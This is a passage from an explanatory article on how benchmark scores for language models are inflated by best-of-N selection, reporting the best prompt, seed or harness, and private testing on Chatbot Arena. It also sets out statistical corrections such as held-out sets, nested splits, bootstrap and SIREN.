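| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified | 68.4 | 75.7 | 79.0 | 69% |
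| Gemma-4-31B, SWE-bench Verified | 56.0 | 61.0 | 74.8 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH (harder problems) | 48.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM-Plus (school maths) | 49.1 | 75.5 | 83.6 | 77% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 70.2 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 46% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, miniF2F (formal proofs) | 19.5 | 25.0 | 32.3 | 43% |

The share captured ranges from 27% to 85%, so an oracle score alone is a poor guide to what a usable system would achieve. The two SWE-bench rows have oracle scores about 4 points apart, but their selected scores differ by almost 15.

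Sometimes a judge is no better than a much simpler rule. On LiveCodeBench, running the public tests gave 75.2%, the same as the judge. For Gemma, always choosing the shortest patch gave 62.8%, more than the judge did. But on a pool from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same rule solved only 29.4%, while a random choice solved 53.8%. Someone who tried both rules and reported the better one would be using the hidden tests to choose the selector.

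Selection by a judge can also lower a benchmark score. On CommonGen, the score fell from 80.5% to 73.0%. The benchmark checks only whether a response includes a given set of concepts, and the judge's preferences didn't match that criterion.

Giving the judge more information can improve its choice without changing the candidates. On one pool of patches from Qwen3.6-27B, the score after selection rose from 67.0% to 69.6% when the judge could also read the project's code. A maintainer has that code too, so this is a fair way to improve the system.

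Evaluators often check a judge by measuring how well its scores correlate with trusted scores, but a judge can do moderately well on this measure and still be poor at picking the best response. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examines 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each from versions of Llama. GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Choosing the response with the highest rating captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. The judge picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

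Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. If all four responses to one prompt are good and all four to another are poor, a judge can get a high correlation by noticing this, even if it can't rank the four responses to either prompt. About 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, and when Landesberg removed those differences, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different values and gave equal ratings to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, so the selector often had to choose at random between tied responses.

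On 7,000 pairs, comparing the two responses directly captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21% when they were rated separately. About 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier, and Landesberg found that the improvement didn't always carry over to choosing among four responses on a limited budget. Evaluators therefore need to measure the quality of the responses a selector picks, using the number of candidates it will face in practice.

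### Why the selecting judge must not also grade

A judge's score for a response reflects both the response's quality and the judge's error. Choosing the response with the highest score favours those with positive errors, so the winner's score tends to be too high. If the same judge supplies the final grade, the reported result includes that error.

The effect can be large even when selection does not improve quality. Suppose all the responses to a question are equally good, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 4 scores will be about 5 points too high on average, and the highest of 40 about 11 points. An evaluator who reported these highest scores would see an apparent improvement that grew with the number of responses, while a separate grader whose errors were unrelated to the judge's would show no improvement.

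In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer 200 science questions and 200 medical questions. A judge chose one of N responses to each question, and a separate, larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the chosen response. On average, the chosen response scored 7.8 points higher than a single response when N was 4, and 17.2 points higher when N was 40. The average grade of all the responses stayed about the same, so the gain came from the choice.

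That gain doesn't show how well the system would do on new questions, because the judge had access to grading criteria that a patient asking a new question wouldn't have. Each question in the study came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good response should contain, and both the judge and the grader used it. In an example from one of the study's prompts, the response should say that oral iron supplements can cause nausea, vomiting and constipation. A judge given that criterion can pick a response that mentions those side effects without knowing anything about iron supplements.

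A separate grader is necessary but not sufficient. The selector must also work without the item's grading criteria, and the grader shouldn't share the selector's biases. If both models prefer longer answers, for example, choosing the longer one will look like an improvement. Zhang and colleagues used two judges, one of which, GPT-OSS-20B, is a smaller model from the same family as the grader.

Their result and Landesberg's are also on different scales. His 21% is a share of the possible gain, while the 17.2 points are an absolute rise in the grade, so the two figures don't show which judge was better.

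### When the oracle score is the right one to report

For some tasks, a user has a near-perfect checker. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can determine whether a proof is valid without a reference proof. In the miniF2F test above, the judge chose among five proofs without Lean's results and reached 25.0%. A user with Lean could check all five and reach the oracle's 32.3%. That figure is a fair score for a system that includes Lean, provided the user already has a correct formal statement of the problem.

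Planning puzzles work the same way. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested a model on Blocksworld, where it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and a simple program can check a plan by following its steps. The model's first plan worked 59.5% of the time. Using the program to pick a valid plan from five attempts raised this to 99.0%. An LLM judge did equally well, but the program needed only about a sixth of the tokens. Stopping at the first valid plan would have used fewer still. Retrying until success inflates scores on hidden tests, but here it is legitimate because the user can do it too.

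Oracle scores are also useful for estimating the most a model could do. Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer systems have good reason to count rare successes, because an attacker can try many times and will usually see when an attempt has worked. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed, so reporting only the 2% would understate the danger.

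This argument is weaker when failed attempts have serious consequences or success is hard to recognise, for example if each failure alerts the target or takes months of laboratory work to discover. A low pass@k also doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better prompt or better tools might raise the chance of success on every attempt.

### Do benchmarks miss most of what models can do?

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious defence of oracle scores in *The Capability Frontier*. They all list an affiliation with Martian, which develops software for choosing which model should answer each question. They argue that ordinary benchmark scores understate what people can get from LLMs, because different models solve different questions and users can generate several responses and keep the best. To measure by how much, they ran 21 models ten times on every question in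 16 benchmarks.

The first estimate uses one response to each question, from the model most likely to answer that question correctly. This cuts the error rate by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark. The second estimate gives each of the 21 models ten tries and counts a question as solved if any response is correct. This cuts the error rate by 82%, the figure in the paper's subtitle.

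The model with the best record on a question may just have been lucky, so Fowler and colleagues correct their first estimate by estimating what the score would be with unlimited responses. On BigCodeBench, a coding test, this lowers the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%. The correction is uncertain because their simulations suggest that its simplest version needs about 50 responses per model, and they had ten. They used a more flexible formula and checked it against a second method.

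Even with a perfect correction, the first estimate requires knowing each model's chance of success on each question. A real program would have to predict this from the question's text, and the study doesn't test such a program. The second estimate requires a judge that is always right and costs nothing. Fowler and colleagues state both assumptions about the judge and write that their frontier is not a deployment strategy. But they also describe the gains as "performance that is achievable today with existing models", which is true only where such a judge exists.

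The ten-try oracle also cost about 55 times as much as the best single model (an average of $9.34 versus $0.17 in the paper's detailed results), although the paper's summary presents the 82% as a comparison at equal cost. Fowler and colleagues expect that trying models one at a time and stopping early would be cheaper.

Guessing could also produce some of the gain, as on any multiple-choice test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the oracle scored 100% with one try from each of the 21 models. If 21 programs had each picked an option at random, at least one would have been right on 99.8% of the questions.

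The 82% is also an average of the percentage cuts in errors on each benchmark. On one small coding test, the best model already scored 97.4%, and raising this to 100% counts as a 100% cut in errors. Averaged across the 16 benchmarks, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 95.2%, a 73% cut in the average error rate.

The argument is strongest for tasks where responses can be checked easily and reliably. On a test of following instructions, which a program can often check, the oracle choosing from ten tries scored 100%, while the best model scored 80%. A user who can write the check could get much of that improvement. On GPQA, however, choosing perfectly requires already knowing the answers.

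### What each label tells a reader

The same eight responses per question can yield several legitimate scores, as in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM-Plus, with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the judge.

| Label | Score (%) | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, estimated by avg@8 | 49.1 | How often someone who asks once gets a correct answer |
| Majority vote over 8 | 66.9 | How often the most common of eight answers is correct |
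| Selected best-of-8 | 75.5 | How often this judge's choice from eight is correct |
| pass@8 | 83.6 | How often at least one of eight is correct, which is also the success rate of a user with a perfect checker |

All of these conclusions apply to similar questions and the same configuration.

A score's label may not show how many attempts the model made. The coding system that scored 76.4% submits one patch per item, so somemight call its score pass@1, although the model made eight attempts. "Best-of-8" doesn't specify whether the best response was chosen using a judge or the hidden tests. Di and colleagues use pass@k for a system that generates N responses and submits k of them, so their pass@5 might involve 100 responses and a reward model, whereas the usual pass@5 would involve five responses and no selector.

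Readers can't always find these details later. Martinez and Franch found that SWE-bench's leaderboards didn't require entrants to explain how they got their results. For some entries, the researchers found little or no public information about how the system worked.

A report that gives the number of attempts but leaves out the selector also understates the computation used. On GSM-Plus, the judge accounted for 98% of the tokens, and the full system used roughly 500 times as many as a single response. A developer comparing the 75.5% with another model's score would need to know what that model could score with the same number of tokens.

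## What happens when the best prompt, setting or run is reported?

An evaluator who tries several prompts, temperatures or runs on the same items and reports the best score can publish a score that is too high, even if they collect one response per item each time and grade every response correctly. A high score comes partly from a good configuration and partly from luck, so choosing the highest one selects for both. The resulting overestimate is called the *winner's curse*.

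### Twenty equally good configurations

Suppose twenty configurations would each answer 70% of new questions correctly, and an evaluator tests them all on 100 items. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046

or 4.6 points. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected value of the highest one is

true accuracy + m × standard error

where m depends only on the number of configurations. For twenty configurations m is 1.87, so the best score averages about 78.6%. On new questions the winner would get 70%, like the other nineteen. The table gives the excess in points for other cases, all with a true accuracy of 70%.

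| Independent configurations | m | Excess on 100 items | Excess on 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.5 | 3.6 |

The excess rises slowly with the number of configurations, and going from 20 to 100 adds only about three points on the smaller test. The excess also falls slowly as the test grows, because halving it takes four times as many items. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) puts this relation in terms of totals, with the first quarter of the observations generating half of the total bias. In the example, luck gives the best of the twenty configurations about 4 extra correct answers after 25 items, and between 8 and 9 after 100.

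The winner's curse is weaker when one configuration is clearly better, because it will usually win without any luck. For two independent configurations whose true accuracies differ by d, the winner's score exceeds its own true accuracy by an average of

s × φ(d / s)

where s is the standard error of the difference between the two scores and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. On 100 items, this gives 2.6 points if both configurations have a true accuracy of 70%, but only 0.6 if one is at 70% and the other at 80%. Trying several prompts is therefore still a good way to find a better one. The mistake is to use the same scores to find it and to report how good it is.

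An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for reporting only the best result. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 50 equally good configurations on 500 items. The best of 50 scored 4.3 points too high on average, and the usual 95% interval around its score contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time. Every interval that missed was too high, because the intervals were wide enough but centred on inflated scores.

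### When the candidates resemble one another

Real configurations are rarely independent. A model tested on the same items with twenty different prompts will mostly get the same questions right and wrong. If the items happen to be easy, all twenty scores rise together. This shared luck is as likely to lower scores as to raise them, and it equally affects an evaluator who tries only one prompt, so only the differences between the prompts contribute to the winner's curse.

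If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the expected excess becomes

m × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, the excess for twenty configurations on 100 items drops from 8.6 points to 3.8. Three independent configurations would produce almost the same excess, 3.9 points, so the pool's *effective number of candidates* is about three.

Statisticians encountered this problem before LLMs existed. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (2014) points out that several corrections for selection bias assumed that estimates were independent, which is unrealistic for data such as gene activity, where many measurements rise and fall together.

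*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (August 2026) measured how much picking the best prompt inflates the reported score. The researchers ran 105 to 111 prompts on two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, across three text-classification tasks: whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence is subjective, and what topic a news story covers. From the stored grades, they repeatedly drew N prompts and m items, picked the prompt that scored best on those items, and compared its score with its accuracy on fresh data. The excess grew with N and shrank as m increased, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. It reached 8.8 points on the subjectivity task with N = 100 and m = 100.

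The researchers estimated the effective number of candidates in two ways. One, the participation ratio, measures how much of the variation in the grades follows a few shared patterns. The other is the number of independent candidates that would produce the observed excess. By both methods, the full pools behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, prompts written by an LLM added the least variety. Their effective number was 2% to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases or mutations of existing ones.

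These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 8.8-point excess. On 100 items, the standard error is at most 5 points, so even four equally good independent prompts would produce an excess of at most 5.1 points. The formula above therefore can't predict the result on the subjectivity task from the effective number alone. Positive correlation between equally good candidates also makes the bias smaller, although the study describes correlated pools as making it worse than in the textbook case.

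The comparison of corrections in the study fits the simple theory better. The researchers compared six ways to report the winner:

- its raw score
- its score on a separate part of the data
- its score minus a bound based on the actual number of prompts
- its score minus the same kind of bound based on the effective number
- cross-fitting, which chooses on one part of the data, scores on another, and then swaps the parts
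- a bootstrap correction, which estimates the excess by resampling the items

The correction based on the effective number did at least as well as every other method on mean squared error. The one based on the actual number subtracted so much that it was worse than no correction.

In the example with twenty configurations, correcting for the number tried can make the error larger. If the twenty behave like three independent configurations, the best score averages 73.9%, which is 3.9 points too high. Subtracting the 8.6 points that would be right for twenty independent configurations gives 65.3%, which is 4.7 points too low. A reader who knows only that a developer tried 100 prompts therefore can't correct the score. They also need to know how often the prompts disagreed, which requires the grades for every prompt on every item.

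### Scoring the winner or the whole tuning procedure

Developers increasingly leave the search for prompts to software, called a tuner. It proposes prompts, tests them on sample items and returns the best one it finds within a budget. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues distinguish two questions about its output. One is which prompt scored highest on the items used in the search. The other is how well a developer would do on new questions, on average, if they ran the same tuner with the same budget and then deployed whatever it returned. In symbols, the second quantity is

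θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))]

Here D is the set of development items, â(B; D) is the prompt that the tuner returns with budget B, W is a new item, and μ is the chance that the prompt leads to a correct answer on W. The average is over development sets, the tuner's own randomness and new items. A winning prompt's score on the items used to select it measures neither this average nor that prompt's accuracy on new items.

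Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN, which begins after the tuner has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the tuner kept.
2. Grade every prompt on the shortlist on a separate pool of items.
3. Split this pool at random into two halves, and use the scores on the first half to give each prompt a weight.
4. Multiply each prompt's score on the second half by its weight, and add up the results.
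5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random splits, and average the ten results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by giving each item's contribution a random multiplier, 2,000 times over, without running the tuner again.

The weights in step 3 are a softmax of the prompts' scores, so a prompt with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ). A small τ gives nearly all the weight to the best prompt, and a large τ spreads the weight more evenly. The researchers prefer gradual weights because a rule that picks a single winner can switch abruptly when two prompts are nearly tied, which makes the confidence intervals less reliable. In step 6, an item's contribution includes its effect on the weights as well as on the final scores.

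The experiment tested the method on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, with eleven open-weight models. Two tuners, random search and a program called DSPy, each used 100 development items and ran at four budgets, which made 176 combinations of subject, tuner, model and budget. The tuners kept shortlists of ten and six prompts, and the separate pools had 1,251 maths items and 1,101 law items.

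The highest score on the pool was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and tuner. Reporting it also changed conclusions about whether tuning had helped. For example, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on maths with its default prompt and 21.4% with the best prompt tuned under one DSPy budget. But the reference value for the tuned system was 19.3%, slightly worse than the default.

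However, that reference value is the expected score of SIREN's own weighted rule, and the experiments used τ = 1, which makes the weights almost equal when scores are fractions between 0 and 1. If nine prompts score 30% and a tenth scores 40%, the tenth gets a weight of 10.9% and the others 9.9% each. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and most of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is probably the real difference between the best prompt and an average one.

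This also makes the comparison with simple holdouts unfair. A holdout picks one prompt on some items and scores it on others. If that prompt really is better than average, the holdout score will be above SIREN's reference, and the difference is counted as an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis comparing each method with what its own rule would achieve on fresh data. The table gives the average size of the error in points and the number of correct verdicts on whether tuning beat the default.

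| Method | Error against SIREN's rule | Correct verdicts | Error against its own rule | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the pool | 1.85 | 109 of 176 | 0.22 | 165 of 176 |
| One split | 1.67 | 121 of 176 | 1.28 | 126 of 176 |
| Best prompt in each of ten splits, averaged | 1.30 | 135 of 176 | 0.56 | 148 of 176 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 167 of 176 | 0.24 | 165 of 176 |

The highest score was only 0.22 points too high when judged by its own rule, and it led to the correct conclusion about tuning as often as SIREN did. This comparison is the relevant one for someone who will deploy the single best prompt. The single split did worst because it scored the chosen prompt on only half of the items, which removed a small bias but added noise.

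The winner's curse was small here because the pools were large and the prompts probably differed in quality or made many of the same mistakes. At an accuracy of 25%, ten independent and equally good prompts would have inflated the best score by about 1.9 points on the maths items. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reporting the best score does much harm on tests with over a thousand items and a short list of prompts. It is better evidence that "the tuned score" is ambiguous, since two reasonable definitions gave results up to three points apart.

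### The best run on a small test

An evaluator can also run a single configuration several times and choose which run to report. The random choices in a run start from a number called a seed, and a different seed usually produces different responses. Zhang and colleagues generated ten responses to each law question with each of five prompts, at a temperature of 1.0, and 11.6% of the question-prompt pairs had both correct and incorrect responses.

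The choice of run matters most on small tests. AIME'24, which researchers often use to compare reasoning models, has 30 competition maths problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each on AIME'24, the 40 problems of AMC'23 and the 500 of MATH500. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the most variation on the two small tests.

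In a later retest, the small model R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A researcher who made ten runs and reported the best would publish about 36% (28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8). That would make the model look as good as FastCuRL, a version with additional training that averaged 36.3% in the same retest. On MATH500, the original model's standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so reporting the best run would barely raise its score.

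Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for correct answers. The developers of OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. In the retest, its three versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, none significantly different from the original model's 28.7%. Hardware and sampling settings also affect scores, so the retest doesn't prove that anyone picked a lucky run. The same model's score on AIME'24 could differ by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

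DeepScaleR, another model trained in this way, did improve on the original model. It averaged 37.0% on AIME'24, and on AIME'25, a newer set of problems, it scored 30.3%, compared with 22.3% for the original. Other gains disappeared on the newer problems. LIMR scored 30.7% on AIME'24, ten points above its starting model, but 7.8% on AIME'25, where the starting model scored 8.7%. Averaging over more seeds on AIME'24 would not have revealed this, because LIMR was better on those 30 problems.

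Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests with at least ten seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. Averaging removes most of the effect of random variation between runs, but not the uncertainty that comes from a test having only 30 problems.

They also recommend choosing the best temperature for each model. If researchers make that choice using AIME'24 itself rather than other items, the winner's curse still inflates the score, but by less. Suppose temperature had no effect on R1-Distill, and a researcher tried eleven temperatures with ten seeds each. Each average would have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the best of the eleven would be about 2.4 points too high.

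### When the configurations really do differ

Some differences between configurations are too large to be luck. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduces four benchmarks and reports that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points. On MatSciBench, a test of materials science, the OpenAI model o4-mini scored 74% with access to tools and 38% without. Differences like these would probably recur in a rerun, so correcting for luck wouldn't remove them. Readers therefore need to know which configuration produced the score.

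A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses two versions of the harness, which is the software around the model. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves it to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted harness uses features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

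In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model achieved this with the adapted harness.

The scores of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, show how much the harness matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports them for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Adapted harness (%) |
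|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The headline scores were the highest in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so luck may explain why "high" beat "max" with the adapted harness. Choosing the best of the six levels may therefore have added about a point, but it can't explain the 36-point gap between the harnesses at the same effort level.

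Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures what a customer could get with the developer's own features. OpenAI and ARC Prize had disagreed about this before. The Decoder reported that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI published a result from its own setup, and ARC Prize replied that it avoided settings specific to one developer to keep comparisons fair.

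With GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize began to report scores from both harnesses and label each one. It also promises to give a reason if it leaves out an effort level. OpenAI led its own announcement with the 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, but ARC Prize published both figures on launch day. Readers could therefore see how much the score depended on the harness, which the higher figure alone would not have shown.

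### Using the same test again and again

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator wrote all the configurations before seeing any scores. A tuner, or a person improving a prompt over several weeks, uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. This can inflate the final score much more.

In an extreme example, someone writes 200 sets of random answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and learns only the total score for each set. The best set will score about 64%. But if they keep all the sets that scored above 50% and answer each question by a majority vote among them, they will score about 80%. Each of these sets is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On new questions, the same method would still score 50%.

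Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015, in work on machine-learning competitions. Their remedy, the Ladder, shows entrants a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. In the same year, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", which returns the training score when it is close to the held-out score, and otherwise returns the held-out score with random noise added. Both methods limit how much each reported score reveals about the test items. Cawley and Talbot had warned in 2010 that choosing a model by its score can overfit the data used for the choice, just as training can.

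Few people tuning a prompt would attempt such an attack, and most searches extract much less information from each score. But counting only the final candidates can still understate the problem. If a tuner tested 500 prompts and kept ten, a correction for choosing the best of ten will be too small if it is based on the same items the tuner used. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by grading the shortlist on items the tuner did not use.

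### Three ways to get an unbiased score

The simplest remedy is to choose a configuration on one set of items, freeze it and run it once on a fresh set. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the final score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen configuration, however many prompts the evaluator tried. Committing to one configuration before any run would also prevent selection among results, but could leave the model with a poor prompt.

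Holding out items for the final test makes that test smaller. If an evaluator has 500 items and keeps half for the final test, the standard error for a model at 70% rises from 2.0 to 2.9 points. Splitting AIME'24 would leave only 15 problems, so it makes more sense to use all of AIME'24 for the selection and report the score on AIME'25. The second set also remains independent of the selection only while nobody acts on its scores. An evaluator who dislikes the result, changes the prompt and tests again is now using the second set for selection too.

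*Nested splits* use the items more efficiently. The evaluator divides them into, say, five parts, sets one aside, runs the entire search on the other four and scores the winning prompt on the part set aside. They repeat this until each part has been set aside once. Every item then counts towards the final average, but no item is used to choose the prompt it helps score. Because the five searches may return different prompts, the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any one prompt. The method also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues ran the complete search 20 times, with four seeds for each of the five parts, to test one model at one budget on the law questions. The average score was 32.4%.

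SIREN gave a close result, 32.7%, in the same experiment, but this doesn't show that SIREN, which uses fewer resources, can replace the full method. In a separate experiment with repeated searches, the 95% interval for the difference between SIREN's rule, applied to one search, and the average prompt returned by the tuner ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points. That extends beyond the margin of one point in either direction that the researchers had set for treating the two as equivalent.

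The third remedy is a *bootstrap correction*, which needs only the stored grades. The evaluator draws a new test of the same size from the original items, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They pick the best configuration on this new test and record how far its score there exceeds its score on the original items. After thousands of repetitions, they subtract the average difference from the score they planned to report. They must choose the winner again each time, because resampling only the original winner's grades would leave the bias in place.

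This correction tends to be too small when the candidates are equally good, because it treats the differences in their original scores as real. For two equally good independent configurations, the formula from the start of this section implies that the correction removes about 71% of the excess on average, or 1.8 of the 2.6 points in the first table. It also can't account for prompts whose grades the evaluator didn't keep.

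Evaluators can also plan the search so that there is less to correct. Testing N prompts on m items requires N × m responses, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* examines how best to divide a fixed number of responses between prompts and items. On tasks where the models were already close to their maximum accuracy, the best plan used nearly all the responses to test more items. Where there was more room to improve, adding prompts remained worthwhile, even though they behaved like only a few independent ones.

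## What happens when entrants to a leaderboard choose which result to show?

On a public leaderboard, an outside organisation tests the models and publishes the scores, but developers still decide which models to enter. If they can test several versions privately, they can list the best one and withdraw the rest. This is the same kind of selection as trying twenty prompts and reporting the highest score.

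Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, lets developers choose which result to show. In 2025, a group of researchers and the site's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, published conflicting estimates of how much this raises scores.

### How votes become ratings

A user of the Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A plain average of each model's wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches. It gives each model a strength β, and the chance that model i beats model j is

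P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a more readable scale:

Arena score = 1000 + 173.7 × β

On this scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their matches, ignoring ties. A 20-point lead corresponds to 53%, so small differences in score matter very little to someone using the models.

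*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), the paper that started the dispute, derives the standard error of a score after n votes against opponents of similar strength. It is about

347 / √n

points, which gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The formula treats the opponents' ratings as known, so real errors may be somewhat larger.

### The private variants before Llama 4

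Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 matches from the Arena, about 150 a day, and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. On the main leaderboard they found 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Meta did most of its testing shortly before it released Llama 4.

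Asking a model who made it isn't entirely reliable. Some of LMArena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by name. But LMArena didn't dispute the count for Meta in its reply to the paper. A more important uncertainty is whether all 27 models were candidates for the same place on the leaderboard, since Meta may have been testing models of several sizes.

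After these tests, Meta made one model public, and it ranked second. This model differed from the Llama 4 model that people could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the Arena. Even an accurate score for the first entry would have misled someone who chose Llama 4 because of it.

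### The simulation and the Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests up to 50 model variants and publishes only the highest score. The variants' true scores varied around an average of 1200. In the revised paper, testing 20 variants raises the expected published score by about 50 points. LMArena's reply addressed an earlier claim of 100 points or more, and one summary in the revised paper still gives an increase of about 100 points for ten variants.

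The researchers also ran tests on the real Arena through Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

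LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain grows with the variance of the scores, and that the researchers chose this variance arbitrarily. LMArena also points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is within the expected noise. The revised paper includes those intervals.

In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena adds that the simulation combines two effects. One is real differences in quality between variants, and finding the better ones is "part of a benchmark's job". The other is luck, which disappears as votes accumulate. In LMArena's own simulation of identical variants, set up with real Arena data, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena expects even this gain to fade, because new users keep voting on the model after its release.

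### How much of the gain is luck?

The scores of the two identical copies had intervals of about plus or minus 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of nearly 11 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 15. Identical copies would then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so LMArena is right that this result is unremarkable.

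Ordinary noise alone helps a developer who can choose which result to show. With a standard error of 10.7 points, the better of two identical entries scores 6 points too high on average, and the best of 20 scores 20 points too high (1.87 × 10.7). That is almost twice LMArena's estimate, mainly because LMArena assumed more votes. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error formula gives an excess of 14 points for the best of 50. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 for the same case because their approximation is too high for 50 variants. The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck therefore differ by only a few points.

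They differ much more about variants that aren't identical. Let σ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and s the standard error of each measured score. If both follow a bell curve, the best of N variants will score above the average variant's true score by

m × √(σ² + s²)

where m is the same multiplier as before, 1.87 for 20 variants. The fraction of this rise that comes from luck is s² / (σ² + s²), and the rest is a real difference in strength. The table applies this to 20 variants, first with no real differences and then with a σ of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use in an example.

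| Votes per variant | σ | Rise from luck | Rise from a better variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 20.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 9.9 | 32.7 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 11.8 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 3.6 | 35.6 |

When the variants differ this much, most of the rise is real. With unlimited votes, the rise would shrink to the amount by which the chosen variant is better than the average one. Singh and colleagues note that the rise wouldn't vanish even then, but they call all of it a bias. If the developer releases the chosen variant, users get the benefit, and LMArena is right not to count that part of the rise as inflation.

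Nobody has published a good estimate of σ. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B were 38 points apart. Equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the two versions probably differ in quality. But one pair is too little evidence to show how much variants usually differ, or whether Meta's 27 differed by as much.

Private testing can also be unfair without making any score inaccurate. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a developer whose models are weaker on average ranks first because it tests several and publishes the best, while its rival enters only one. The winning model may well be the better of the two available to users. But its rank is poor evidence that its developer builds better models, since the rival might have had a stronger variant that it never tested.

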